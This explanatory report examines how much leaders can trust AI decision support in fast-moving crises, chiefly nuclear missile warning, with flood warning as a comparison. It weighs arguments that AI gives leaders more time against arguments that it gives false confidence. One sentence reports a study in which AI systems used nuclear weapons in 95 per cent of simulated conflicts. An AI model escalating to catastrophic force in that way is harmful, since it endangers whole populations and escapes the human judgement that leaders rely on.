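# Trust and Verification of AI Decision Support for Leaders in Time-Critical Crises

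## How information reaches a leader in a crisis, and where AI enters

An artificial intelligence (AI) decision-support system is software that collects, interprets or ranks information, or suggests options, for a person who then decides. Armed forces and civil authorities use such systems, and plan more of them, for crises in which a president, a commander or a mayor has minutes or hours to act. A leader in that position cannot inspect the sensors or redo the analysis, and so depends on what other people and machines report. Specialists disagree about how much leaders should rely on AI for this. Some expect it to give leaders a clearer picture and more time, others expect it to give them unwarranted confidence, and a third group would rely on it only where somebody can check the output.

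Nuclear missile warning dominates the debate because it combines a very short deadline with the gravest possible mistake. The United States has published more about its procedures than other nuclear powers, so it usually serves as the example, but its arrangements are not universal. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) point out in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that India and Pakistan place authority over nuclear weapons in collective bodies under their prime ministers, and that China's arrangements are simpler and newer.

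### From sensor to president

Early warning means detecting and assessing a possible attack or disaster before its effects arrive. For nuclear weapons, it is one function of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which is made up of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. American NC3 consists of about 204 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The Department of Defense mainly wants it to ensure that an authorised order gets through under any conditions and that nobody uses a weapon without one.

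If Russia launches a missile from a silo, infrared sensors on American satellites detect the heat of its engines almost at once, as Knight-Boyle explains in *All the King's Weapons* (2025). Ground stations process the signal and send it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces. Duty teams at NORAD and STRATCOM then tell their commanders how confident they are that an attack is coming. In the timeline in Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), the teams have until the fourth minute to report no, medium or high confidence.

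Medium or high confidence sets off a conference call. Knight-Boyle writes that staff normally try to establish what is happening first, then bring in more senior people, and add the president only if the matter warrants it. In a massive surprise attack, they would skip most of these steps and call the president immediately. The STRATCOM commander describes the threat and the possible responses. Other advisers speak if the president asks them to, and some may not join in time. If the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the duty officer at the Pentagon opens a formal decision conference. The president can then pick a prepared option from a book that a military aide carries, ask planners for a different one, or wait.

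*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study of this process commissioned by Congress, found that when time is shortest, the assessment would probably reach the president by voice or video link. By then, a stream of infrared readings has been reduced to a confidence level and a few spoken sentences, so a good deal depends on the person or system that summarized the readings.

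Chambers and colleagues describe three checks against false alarms. Human analysts compare the warning data with the international situation, a second kind of sensor has to confirm the event, and the conference then draws in other independent sources.

Dual phenomenology is the requirement that two kinds of sensor, working on different physical principles, confirm a missile warning. A satellite detects heat and a radar detects reflected radio waves, so whatever causes a false alarm in one will probably not cause one in the other. Suppose, for illustration, that each produced a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If they failed independently, both would do so on the same day about once in a million days. But any component that handles both signals, such as a shared computer or a program that merges them, can corrupt both at once. The failures would then not be independent, and the one-in-a-million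 figure would no longer hold.

The dual phenomenology rule also takes time to satisfy. The United States has five early-warning radar sites of the main type, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. Knight-Boyle writes that they would first detect a long-range missile roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it started. Blair puts the president's first briefing at minute nine or ten. Public accounts do not quite agree on whether both kinds of sensor must detect the threat before the alarm is raised. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system raises an alert only after two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. In Knight-Boyle's account, the president could hear of an attack, and even order a launch, before the ground radars have reported. Blair's timings fit her account better. The rule probably applies more strictly to the final assessment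 than to the first phone call.

### The time budget

Blair's schedule for an attack with land-based Russian missiles runs as follows.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the launch |
| 4 | Warning teams report their level of confidence |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and dial in advisers |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
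| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–22 | The president gives an order, the Pentagon transmits it, and crews authenticate it |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate |

That leaves the president about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on launch authority gives a similar figure of less than ten. A timeline from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative leaves two or three minutes at best, after officials have worked out whether the attack is real. The group's separate analysis, *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time*, gives an upper limit. American land-based missiles need two minutes to launch and submarine missiles need twelve. Subtracting those times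 from a flight of just under thirty minutes leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for warning and decision together.

Missiles launched from submarines near the American coast could arrive in about 15 minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. Blair gives no schedule for that case, but his figures allow a rough estimate. The steps before deliberation take ten minutes, and those between the president's order and the first American launch take five. The president would therefore have no time to deliberate unless the staff shortened the earlier steps. Blair also expects that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines would probably escape detection throughout their flight, in which case the warning chain would never start.

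All these numbers measure the time available for one option, which is to fire the missiles in fixed silos before incoming warheads destroy them. Submarines on patrol can hide, so a president who waits still has forces to respond with, and Chambers and colleagues note that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch under warning. They also consider a massive surprise strike the least likely of the extreme cases they examined. A war that escalates over hours or days would give leaders more time, but they would face harder questions, such as what an adversary's last strike meant and whether another is coming.

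### What people added in 1983 and 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said he had not been sure. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, he doubted the warning system, which had only recently entered service, and ground radar had not confirmed any launch. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

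On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators correctly detected a fast, multi-stage object. It was a large research rocket that scientists had launched from Norway's north-western coast to study the northern lights, but its profile resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Officers tracking the rocket determined within minutes that it was not heading for Russia. Norway had notified Moscow of the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Analysts still dispute how dangerous the episode was.

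Petrov judged what a real attack would look like, which the satellite system could not do. In 1995, the missing information was in a written notice that went astray. Dual phenomenology would have helped much less in that case, because a second sensor would only have confirmed that a real rocket was in flight. The notice was a confidence-building measure, which is a step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding leading to conflict. Other examples include information exchanges and hotlines.

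Writers on AI often cite Petrov as proof that a human must stay in the chain. The case is good evidence that people can catch a machine's error, and Chambers and colleagues add that staff correctly identified every past false missile warning, including the American ones of 1979 and 1980, before it led to a presidential decision on nuclear use. But no real attack has ever tested whether an officer in Petrov's position would wrongly dismiss a true warning.

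Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting that output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, warns that automation bias can turn a decision-maker into someone who merely watches a machine decide. Calibrated trust means relying on a system in proportion to how accurate it is on the task at hand. Petrov's scepticism suited a new and poorly proven satellite network, but it would have been a mistake with a system that had a long and excellent record.

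### Where AI can enter the chain

The word "AI" covers very different kinds of software. A narrow classifier takes one fixed kind of input and returns one of a few labels, usually with a score. It might label a heat source a missile with 97 per cent confidence. Engineers can run it on thousands of recorded launches and harmless events and count its mistakes. Some narrow systems follow rules that people wrote, so the same input always produces the same output, while others learn patterns from examples. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, is trained on enormous quantities of text to continue a passage piece by piece. This allows it to summarise a stack of reports, answer questions about them or propose a plan. Its mistakes are much harder to count because nobody can list its possible outputs in advance. It can also present invented information as fluently as facts.

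Learned classifiers and language models are both opaque, meaning that users, and often developers, cannot see how a system reached its output. Opacity does less harm when somebody can compare the output with what turned out to be there.

AI can enter earliest at detection, a task that suits a classifier. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing one for the US Space Force. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Agahi also describes proposals to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and to search sensor readings for signs that the equipment itself has failed.

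Next, fusion software combines data from different sensors. It matches a satellite's detection with a radar's track, so that operators can see whether the two refer to the same object and can question a signal that only one sensor picked up. Intelligence analysis then adds context. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes image-recognition programs that look for mobile launchers in satellite pictures, and language programs that search diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for hints of a change in alert status. Finally, forecasting uses troop movements and weapons deployments to estimate how likely an attack or an escalation is.

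Closer to the leader, software can generate options. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to recommend courses of action within moments, while commanders keep the final say. They also describe simulation tools that commanders can already use to explore "what if" questions. At the final stage, a language model could draft the briefing, condensing everything from the earlier stages into the few sentences that a commander reads to the president.

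Checking gets harder along this route. Space launches and missile tests take place every week, so there is constant feedback on how well a detector works. There is almost no such feedback on forecasts that an adversary is about to use nuclear weapons, and an option that nobody chose has no result to examine. The language model at the end of the route may summarise its inputs faithfully and still repeat their errors, while leaving out the warning signs to keep the summary short.

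### What is in use in late 2026

Much of NC3 is secret, but public accounts agree on the general outline. Mishra and Reiner write that missile-warning systems already use rule-based AI to identify a launch and its trajectory, and that human operators then validate the result. Saltini and colleagues also describe threat-assessment algorithms in the network that merges warning data, automated and continuous reports on the readiness of nuclear forces, software that presents options to commanders at STRATCOM and NORAD, and programs that compose a launch message once a person has decided. NORAD's Pathfinder tool combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. In November 2026, Agahi still described the early-warning systems as semi-automated and dependent on human interpretation.

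It is less clear whether the most advanced models are being integrated into NC3. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that this has begun. They point to STRATCOM's commander, General Anthony Cotton, who in 2025 called AI central to modernisation, and to the work of OpenAI and Anthropic with American nuclear-weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. This evidence is indirect, because a laboratory can test a language model on nuclear research without the model being installed in a warning centre. Scharre and Depp (2026) say that the integration of AI into nuclear operations is for now "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continues on matters such as the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. It has used AI for analysis and planning in the war with Iran.

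Scharre and Depp's account looks the better supported. However, most NC3 systems serve conventional as well as nuclear missions, and a president in a nuclear crisis would also draw on ordinary intelligence reports. A language model used by intelligence analysts could therefore shape a nuclear decision without being part of NC3.

The US government is committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service traces this wording to the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy, and Congress added in its defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Neither text specifies how much of the information that human receives may come from software.

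The most specific public plan dates from September 2026, when the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for AI that can identify space and missile threats (Peck, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, 2026). In its notice, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the unit requested software that merges live video, satellite images, radar feeds and classified reports into a continuously updated picture. Data must reach the display within five seconds of arriving, and ideally within two. Each output must show its reasoning, a confidence score and the data's provenance, which is the record of where the data came from, when, and what happened to it on the way.

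Those are sensible demands, and a leader's staff would need all of them met to question a machine's assessment. But the software must also feed other machines directly, and its alerts should support fully automated workflows as well as those that include an analyst. Bidders must supply documentation for the government's own evaluation, but they don't have to demonstrate that they can validate the model on representative operational cases. The unit only counts that ability in a bid's favor. The notice concerns space and missile threats in general, not nuclear warning specifically. It is a request for prototypes, so nothing it describes should count as a capability in service.

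### A flood beside the missile

Information about a river flood reaches a leader through a similar chain. Gauges, weather radar and satellites measure rain and water levels. A forecasting centre feeds the data into a model of the river basin, forecasters decide whether to issue a warning, and an emergency manager briefs a mayor or governor, who decides whether to evacuate a town. AI can help at the same points, from spotting a broken gauge to drafting the briefing.

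Floods give leaders more time than missile alerts do. On a large river, forecasters may follow a crest for days before it arrives. A flash flood, which develops within hours of heavy rain, is closer to the missile case, and a dam failure is closer still. Leaders also tend to have better decision aids in floods. Chambers and colleagues contrast the voice call of a missile alert with the hurricane models that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the American weather agency, provides for other decisions under pressure. They reported in 2019 that the Air Force was leading development of a decision-support tool to narrow that gap.

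How often a crisis occurs may matter more than how much time it allows. Floods happen somewhere every week, so forecasters can compare each prediction with the actual flooding. A mayor in a river town may live through several warnings in one term and learn how far to believe them, which is how calibrated trust normally develops. A president who received a real nuclear warning would be facing one for the first time, prepared only by exercises and other people's false alarms. Floods also involve no opponent with a reason to falsify the readings. For missile warning, Chambers and colleagues already listed the risk that a third party might hack the system and inject false information to trigger an alarm.

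## The case that AI helps leaders see more clearly and decide with more time

The case for AI decision support starts with how little of the available information reaches leaders today. In *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024), a public interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, said that without AI, terabytes of data would "hit the floor" because his staff cannot get through them. He wanted AI to help with surveillance material, tracking the state of his own forces and planning, but not to present options to the president.

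Some people outside the armed forces hold similar views. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI can recognise patterns faster and analyse data more fully than a person, which could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025), writing for an arms-control group, sets the same limit on AI's role as Cotton does.

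### Reading more, and cross-checking it

Before fusion software can match a satellite's detection with a radar's track, it has to align the two in time and position, because the sensors report at different times, in different formats and with different errors. It then calculates where the object should appear to the radar. The software raises its estimate of the probability that the missile is real if the radar detects something there, and lowers it if the radar doesn't. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to do this faster than present methods and to help tell warheads from decoys. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also lists faster resolution of conflicting signals as a possible benefit.

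A heat signature allows a more specific comparison. Six American infrared satellites in geostationary orbit and a network of lower ones watch for launches, according to Gulf Times' *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches*. A missile brightens as its engine ignites, moves as it climbs and fades when the engine burns out. Software can turn those readings into a curve, compare it with the curves of recorded launches, and report the closest matches with a score for each. A good match indicates to the staff the probable type of missile, and so its range. Finding no match is also useful because it may point to a false alarm. Sunlight on high clouds, which caused the Soviet alarm of 1983, would be unlikely to brighten, climb and burn out like a rocket.

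The same comparison would have helped the Russian radar crews less in 1995, because they were tracking a real rocket. A language model that searched recent notices whenever an unexplained track appeared might have found Norway's launch notice in seconds, if it had access to it. Nobody has tested this, but a wider search could more plausibly have prevented this false alarm than the other one.

Software can find a faulty sensor by learning the normal range of each instrument's readings and how they vary with those of nearby instruments. If a river gauge jumps two metres in a minute while the gauges just upstream and downstream stay flat, a flood is very unlikely to be the cause. The software flags the gauge, and forecasters can disregard its readings until someone has checked it. In missile warning, the same method could show a duty officer that a detector had been giving odd readings for an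 hour before the alarm.

McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to the network that carries the data. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, they suggest that monitoring software could detect intrusions and system errors sooner than people can. If an enemy disabled some warning satellites, software might also find commercial or allied satellites to replace them.

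### Where the extra time would come from

A leader's time to decide is whatever the other steps leave over:

time to decide = time until the response must begin − time to assess and brief − time to carry out the order

With Blair's figures for land-based Russian missiles, the president has 22 − 10 − 5 = 7 minutes to decide. As a hypothetical example, if AI cut two minutes from the assessment and one from the order, the president would have ten.

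McDonnell and colleagues propose ways to save time before and after the decision. Beforehand, AI tools could help assess the attack, generate options and compare them for feasibility, collateral damage and the adversary's likely response. Afterward, faster communications and validation could shorten a step they estimate at 5 to 15 minutes.

They also suggest using AI to protect the forces by concealing weapons, placing decoys or helping a small staff aboard an aircraft do more of the work of a command post. Leaders who expect their missiles and communications to survive an attack have less reason to fire before it lands, so they are under much less pressure to decide quickly.

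AI could save leaders much more time before any launch. After an American U-2 aircraft photographed Soviet forces in Cuba in October 1962, at least 36 hours passed before senior officials heard about it. Analysts had to receive the film, process it and interpret it, partly with a room-sized computer that estimated the lengths of missiles. McDonnell and colleagues think an AI system that shortened this delay might have been useful. The delay was about 300 times the seven minutes in Blair's schedule, so even a modest improvement in intelligence work could help a leader more than a perfect missile classifier.

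To detect preparations early, software would build a record of normal activity from repeated observations of bases, warehouses and roads. It would then flag departures from that record, such as new construction, unusual vehicle movements or the sudden dispersal of key personnel. An analyst would examine what it flagged and decide whether to warn anyone. Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, also argues that AI can flag signs of change long before an analyst would spot them, which leaves more time to warn leaders, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

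Faster planning could also widen the president's choice. Cotton said he would like to answer a president's request with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. On Blair's timetable, a plan that takes two minutes could be a real alternative to the prepared options in the book, while one that takes two hours would probably come too late. 404 Media's *Why the US General In Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI* quotes Cotton as saying in October 2024 that the United States was already developing "human led" decision-support tools for complex, time-sensitive scenarios.

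### Several motives for one act

Sensors show what an adversary is doing, but a leader also needs to know why. International relations scholars Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler addressed this problem in a 2024 article on nuclear crises. They summarise their argument in a policy brief in Erskine's collection, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*.

Holmes and Wheeler's central concept is security dilemma sensibility. A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety frighten another, whose reaction then seems to confirm the first state's fears. Leaders with this sensibility stay open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear, and recognise that their own actions may have contributed to it. This is hard when they are frightened themselves. Holmes and Wheeler think AI can help because its analysis is unemotional. It can search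 historical and current data for patterns that analysts overlook, and help leaders see the different motives that might lie behind an act.

Thought experiments on the Cuban missile crisis and on Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that simulated nuclear war, illustrate how AI might help leaders interpret an adversary's actions. During Able Archer, parts of the Soviet armed forces moved to an unusual level of alert. That could have meant that Moscow was preparing to attack, or that it feared the exercise was cover for an attack by NATO. Leonard Perroots, an American general, recommended that US forces not raise their own readiness. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) quotes a later report by the president's intelligence advisory board, which called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". The board found that the officers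 had been right, but had acted on instinct. An AI system that set out both explanations, with the evidence for each, might have given Perroots better grounds for his recommendation.

AI can interpret data and suggest actions, but it cannot feel fear or trust, according to *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, Scimex's summary of Holmes and Wheeler's article. Trust between leaders often grows out of meeting face to face, and Holmes and Wheeler think these relationships often resolve conflicts. Even if AI correctly identified that Moscow was frightened, a president would still have to reassure its leaders. Relying too much on AI could depersonalise diplomacy.

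### Thinking through escalation

McDonnell and colleagues suggest a related tool that would compare each side's doctrine and standard procedures. It would look for routine actions, such as a missile test or a reconnaissance flight, that could cross one of the opponent's red lines during a crisis. Leaders could then postpone the action, or at least order it knowing the risk.

*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) goes further, arguing that the Pentagon should use language models to estimate how an adversary would respond to particular strikes. Peters works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. The model would draw on profiles of Chinese leaders, their assumed objectives, the forces on each side and how much each side believes is at stake. In Peters's invented example, the United States destroys a naval base on the Chinese island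 of Hainan with conventional weapons, and the model gives these probabilities.

| Chinese response | Probability |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| No response | 20% |
| Nuclear strike on the American base in Guam | 10% |
| Nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

A briefing that gave only the most likely response would leave out a 12 per cent chance of nuclear attack. Peters also imagines a president who has ordered a nuclear strike in response to a Chinese one and wants the war to stop there. A commander could run several strike options through the model to see which was most likely to end the conflict and which was most likely to bring a full-scale nuclear response. People would still make the choice, using the result as one input among several. Peters mentions a King's College London study in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated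 conflicts, and agrees that no computer should decide whether to use them. But Peters argues that if models can predict an adversary better than people can, it would be "irresponsible not to use them".

Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI's value lies in mapping the routes a crisis could take, and that prediction is the wrong test. A staff can examine a handful of scenarios, while a group of specialised models might examine millions and show where escalation tends to run out of control. Keay, who runs simulations of this kind, adds that refusing to use such tools is also risky, because nuclear strategy would still rest on a few historical crises and a limited number of war games.

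### The comparison with human advisers

Much of the case for AI decision support rests on human failings. Duty officers get tired, frightened people can fix on one explanation, and advisers who think alike may never hear the objection they need. This argument long predates modern AI. In the early 1950s the United States began building SAGE, a computer network for defence against Soviet bombers. Its purpose, in a phrase Sankaran quotes, was to supplement "the fallible, comparatively slow-reacting mind and hand of man".

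McDonnell and colleagues judge that most of the advice President Kennedy received during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis would have led to nuclear war if he had followed it. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, and to a lesser extent George Ball at the State Department argued against military action, and their view prevailed. Because a future president may have no such advisers, McDonnell and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results its designers want, to train option-generating software to avoid escalation.

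Sankaran proposes something similar for missile warning. Existing systems already spare leaders much of the information overload but do little about the fear of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Sankaran would like an algorithm, trained on past false alarms, that could generate arguments that no attack is under way when everyone else believes one is. Both tools would be deliberately biased, and leaders would need to know about the bias to weigh the advice.

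Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the dangers of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions, or of reducing the human role in them, probably outweigh the benefits. But he still accepts that AI could improve early warning and that people will always be "highly fallible".

If so, the fair comparison is between a briefing prepared with AI and the one a leader would get without it, which in the shortest crises amounts to a confidence level and a few spoken sentences. A system could make serious mistakes and still improve on that. Even a system less accurate than the staff could help if it tended to be wrong in different cases, because the staff could recheck their work wherever the two disagreed.

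### What must hold

The systems learn mostly from peacetime data but have to work in a crisis. Messmer points out that there is little data from nuclear crises, and McDonnell and colleagues add that the same act can mean different things in peacetime and during a war. The data also has to be genuine, and Cotton's own proposal was for AI that works on validated data.

Time saved by AI helps only if it reaches the leader and the leader uses it to think. In Blair's schedule, notifying the president and dialling in advisers takes about half of the ten minutes before the president deliberates, and a better classifier would not shorten those steps. If each side used its faster tools to act sooner, the extra time would disappear.

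Staff would need to trust the tools about as much as the tools' reliability justifies, and to keep the skills to notice when one fails. McDonnell and colleagues warn that a badly implemented system could increase nuclear risk.

The claims about adversaries' intentions require the most of the technology. Peters's argument requires a model whose probabilities are more accurate than an expert's. Keay's requires less, since the model only has to have mapped the route a crisis actually takes, but somebody still has to find that route among millions of others in time.

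## The case that AI gives leaders false confidence

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan, who set up the Pentagon's first operational AI programme, welcomes the agreement but thinks it overshadows a harder problem. People could keep full authority over every launch and still decide badly because AI had made them too sure of what was happening.

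### Confidence from outside the nuclear system

AI tools outside NC3 can shape a nuclear decision too. Shanahan's examples are the image-recognition models of Project Maven, which the Pentagon uses to analyse intelligence, and the language models that staff use to define problems and plan missions. A promise about nuclear launch doesn't cover either, and assessments that draw on them may not be labelled as AI-assisted.

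In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3), but he considered its indirect use almost certain. He probably understated direct use. Participants in workshops described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) broadly agreed that AI was already in early warning and signals processing, though they may have been counting older rule-based software.

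Errors from outside NC3 could mislead a careful staff even if nobody defers blindly to a machine, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose analysts put the chance that an adversary is preparing a nuclear strike at 1 per cent. They then receive a report that is ten times more likely to appear if the preparations are real than if they are not, which raises the chance to about 9 per cent. Two more such reports from other agencies would raise it to about 91 per cent if all three were independent. But if all three rest on one satellite image that one program misread, the staff has only one piece of evidence, and the correct figure is still about 9 per cent.

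Erskine and Miller (2026) point out in *Computer says, "war"* that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, which often cooperate badly and may each build their own AI systems. A president might then receive conflicting assessments, or a single assessment that blends them and hides the conflict.

One reply, made in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), is that leaders are too sure of themselves to follow a machine against their own judgement. The article adds that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". This is a good answer to the fear of a chatbot advising the president, but it doesn't adequately address Shanahan's concern, because a president can't discount a machine's contribution without knowing about it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI (software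 that produces new text or images) in assessments that support nuclear options.

A better reply is that the problem is older than AI. Agencies could always mistake several reports from one source for independent evidence, and Shanahan accepts that some of the effects may differ little from past ones. In War on the Rocks, Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin as saying that the existing warning system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". AI would mainly add scale, since one model can serve many agencies and repeat the same mistake in all their reports.

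Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, agree that errors can spread unnoticed past human overseers, but they propose measuring the risk with a method used to regulate nuclear power stations. Engineers start with a fault, such as false threat data generated by a model. They estimate the chance that backup systems miss it, then the chance that operators fail to check it against the original readings, and so on until a false warning leads to a launch. Multiplying these chances gives the risk from that fault. States could agree to keep the total risk below, say, one accidental launch in ten million years. The calculation has to allow for operators checking less carefully because a backup system has already approved the data. Saltini and Pan concede that it may not be possible to calculate these figures with confidence.

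### Synthetic foresight

Leaders can also become too sure about the future. James Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, makes this argument in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026). Forecasting uses data to estimate how likely an event is, while foresight explores what might happen so that planners are less surprised if it does. A war game in which a rival uses nuclear weapons is an exercise in foresight, and nobody should take it as a prediction.

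Generative AI blurs this distinction. It can produce hundreds of detailed scenarios with maps, timelines and percentages, and a story with "70 per cent" attached looks like a finding. Johnson calls the result "synthetic foresight" and describes three ways it could make a crisis more dangerous.

Repeated simulation may make rare paths to nuclear war seem normal. Suppose a model keeps simulating a Chinese nuclear response to American naval movements near Taiwan. Officers who see that outcome often enough may start to plan around it, even if it is unlikely. Human analysts have tended to underestimate the risk of catastrophe instead, because most predicted catastrophes never happen and a failed prediction damages an analyst's reputation. The training material may also bias models towards escalation, since scholars write much more about wars than about crises that did not lead to war.

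The best reply is that planners should think about unlikely disasters, and did so throughout the Cold War without AI. Peters's invented forecast for Hainan was useful because it kept a 12 per cent chance of nuclear attack in view. The danger is real only if the percentages are unfounded or people stop paying attention to them. Both could happen, but Johnson doesn't show how often they would.

AI may also make ambiguous acts look hostile. In 2025, after American strikes on Iran, Iran attacked an American base in Qatar in a way that avoided casualties. Human analysts understood this as restraint. Johnson thinks a generative system might have classed it simply as aggression because it would have missed the political context. As the previous section explained, Holmes and Wheeler expect AI to help leaders see several motives behind an act. Who is right may depend on what the software displays.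 Leaders are more likely to consider other motives if it shows two explanations with the evidence for each than if it shows a single label such as "hostile, high confidence". Johnson accepts that well-designed systems could encourage restraint, and he cites reports that analytic tools clarified activity at Pakistani bases during a recent crisis with India, reducing the risk that anyone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations.

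Finally, each side may react to AI-generated scenarios in ways that make them come true. In a hypothetical case, country A begins its yearly missile exercise, and country B's software raises its estimate of an attack within three days from 2 per cent to 15. B's defence minister still thinks an attack unlikely, but disperses some bombers as a precaution. A's software counts dispersed bombers as a sign of attack and raises its own estimate from 5 per cent to 30, so A keeps its launchers in the field after the exercise was due to end. With launchers still in the field and no exercise to explain them, B's software raises its estimate to 60 per cent.

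Neither government in this case has decided to attack, and both programs have detected real changes in the other side's forces. Both programs wrongly treat those changes as independent evidence of intent, even though their own side's precautions helped cause them.

Spirals like this don't require AI, and the Soviet alert during Able Archer had some of the same features. Designers could reduce the risk by giving the software a record of its own side's movements and asking it how a frightened opponent would respond to them. Governments can also choose their precautions more carefully. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, Dennis Phua observes that leaders need less confidence to take a precaution than to decide what an event means. Phua suggests they ask whether the other side can see the response, and whether it is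 reversible, commits them to anything or narrows their later options. B's dispersal of bombers was reversible, but A could see it.

### A crisis without precedent

A system can also create false confidence by working well for years. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made this argument in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025). Machine learning works best on cases that resemble the examples it was trained on, and there are no examples of a nuclear war between two nuclear powers. A system trained without such examples might pass every peacetime test and earn its operators' trust. In a real crisis, when people depended on it most, the system would face conditions that were not in its training data.

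Scharre compared nuclear warning systems with self-driving cars. Engineers improved the cars by testing them on the roads where people would use them, and there were accidents along the way. Nobody can test a nuclear warning system in a nuclear war, and nobody would accept the accidents. Accuracy of 80 or 90 per cent might be enough in many fields, but it is far too low for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

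Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, took the other side in the CSIS debate. She would allow AI almost everywhere in NC3 except in the automatic release of weapons. She conceded that training data is scarce, but the main uses she proposed were recognising patterns, classifying objects and calculating flight paths, with a person making the judgement. She and Scharre disagreed less than the debate format suggested, as he accepted AI that identifies a mobile missile launcher in an image but rejected AI that predicts a surprise attack.

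Mineiro's distinction is the best reply to the argument from novelty. Launch detectors, unlike forecasts of an adversary's intentions, can be trained on regular missile tests, and a rocket engine gives off much the same heat in a test as in a war. A large attack could still differ from any test in its number of missiles and its use of decoys and jamming.

People lack experience of nuclear war too, but Scharre said that they can adapt to new conditions and that AI cannot. He gave Petrov as an example, although Petrov relied partly on an untested belief about how an American attack would begin. General-purpose models have become much better at unfamiliar problems since Scharre spoke in January 2025, so his description of AI as "effectively blind" outside its training data is now too strong. His point about testing holds up better, because even if a more capable model might cope with a nuclear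 crisis, nobody could have measured its error rate beforehand.

### Faster machines and hurried people

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that checking a system's output may use up the time that AI saves leaders. Even a very accurate detector will occasionally report a launch that never happened, and the stakes are so high that staff must check for this error. In the previous section's hypothetical, AI saved three minutes and gave the president ten instead of seven. If staff needed four extra minutes to check the output, the president would have six minutes, one fewer than without AI.

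The objection concerns only additional checks. Staff already compare satellite warnings with radar and the international situation. If the software sets out its evidence clearly, the same checks might also cover its output.

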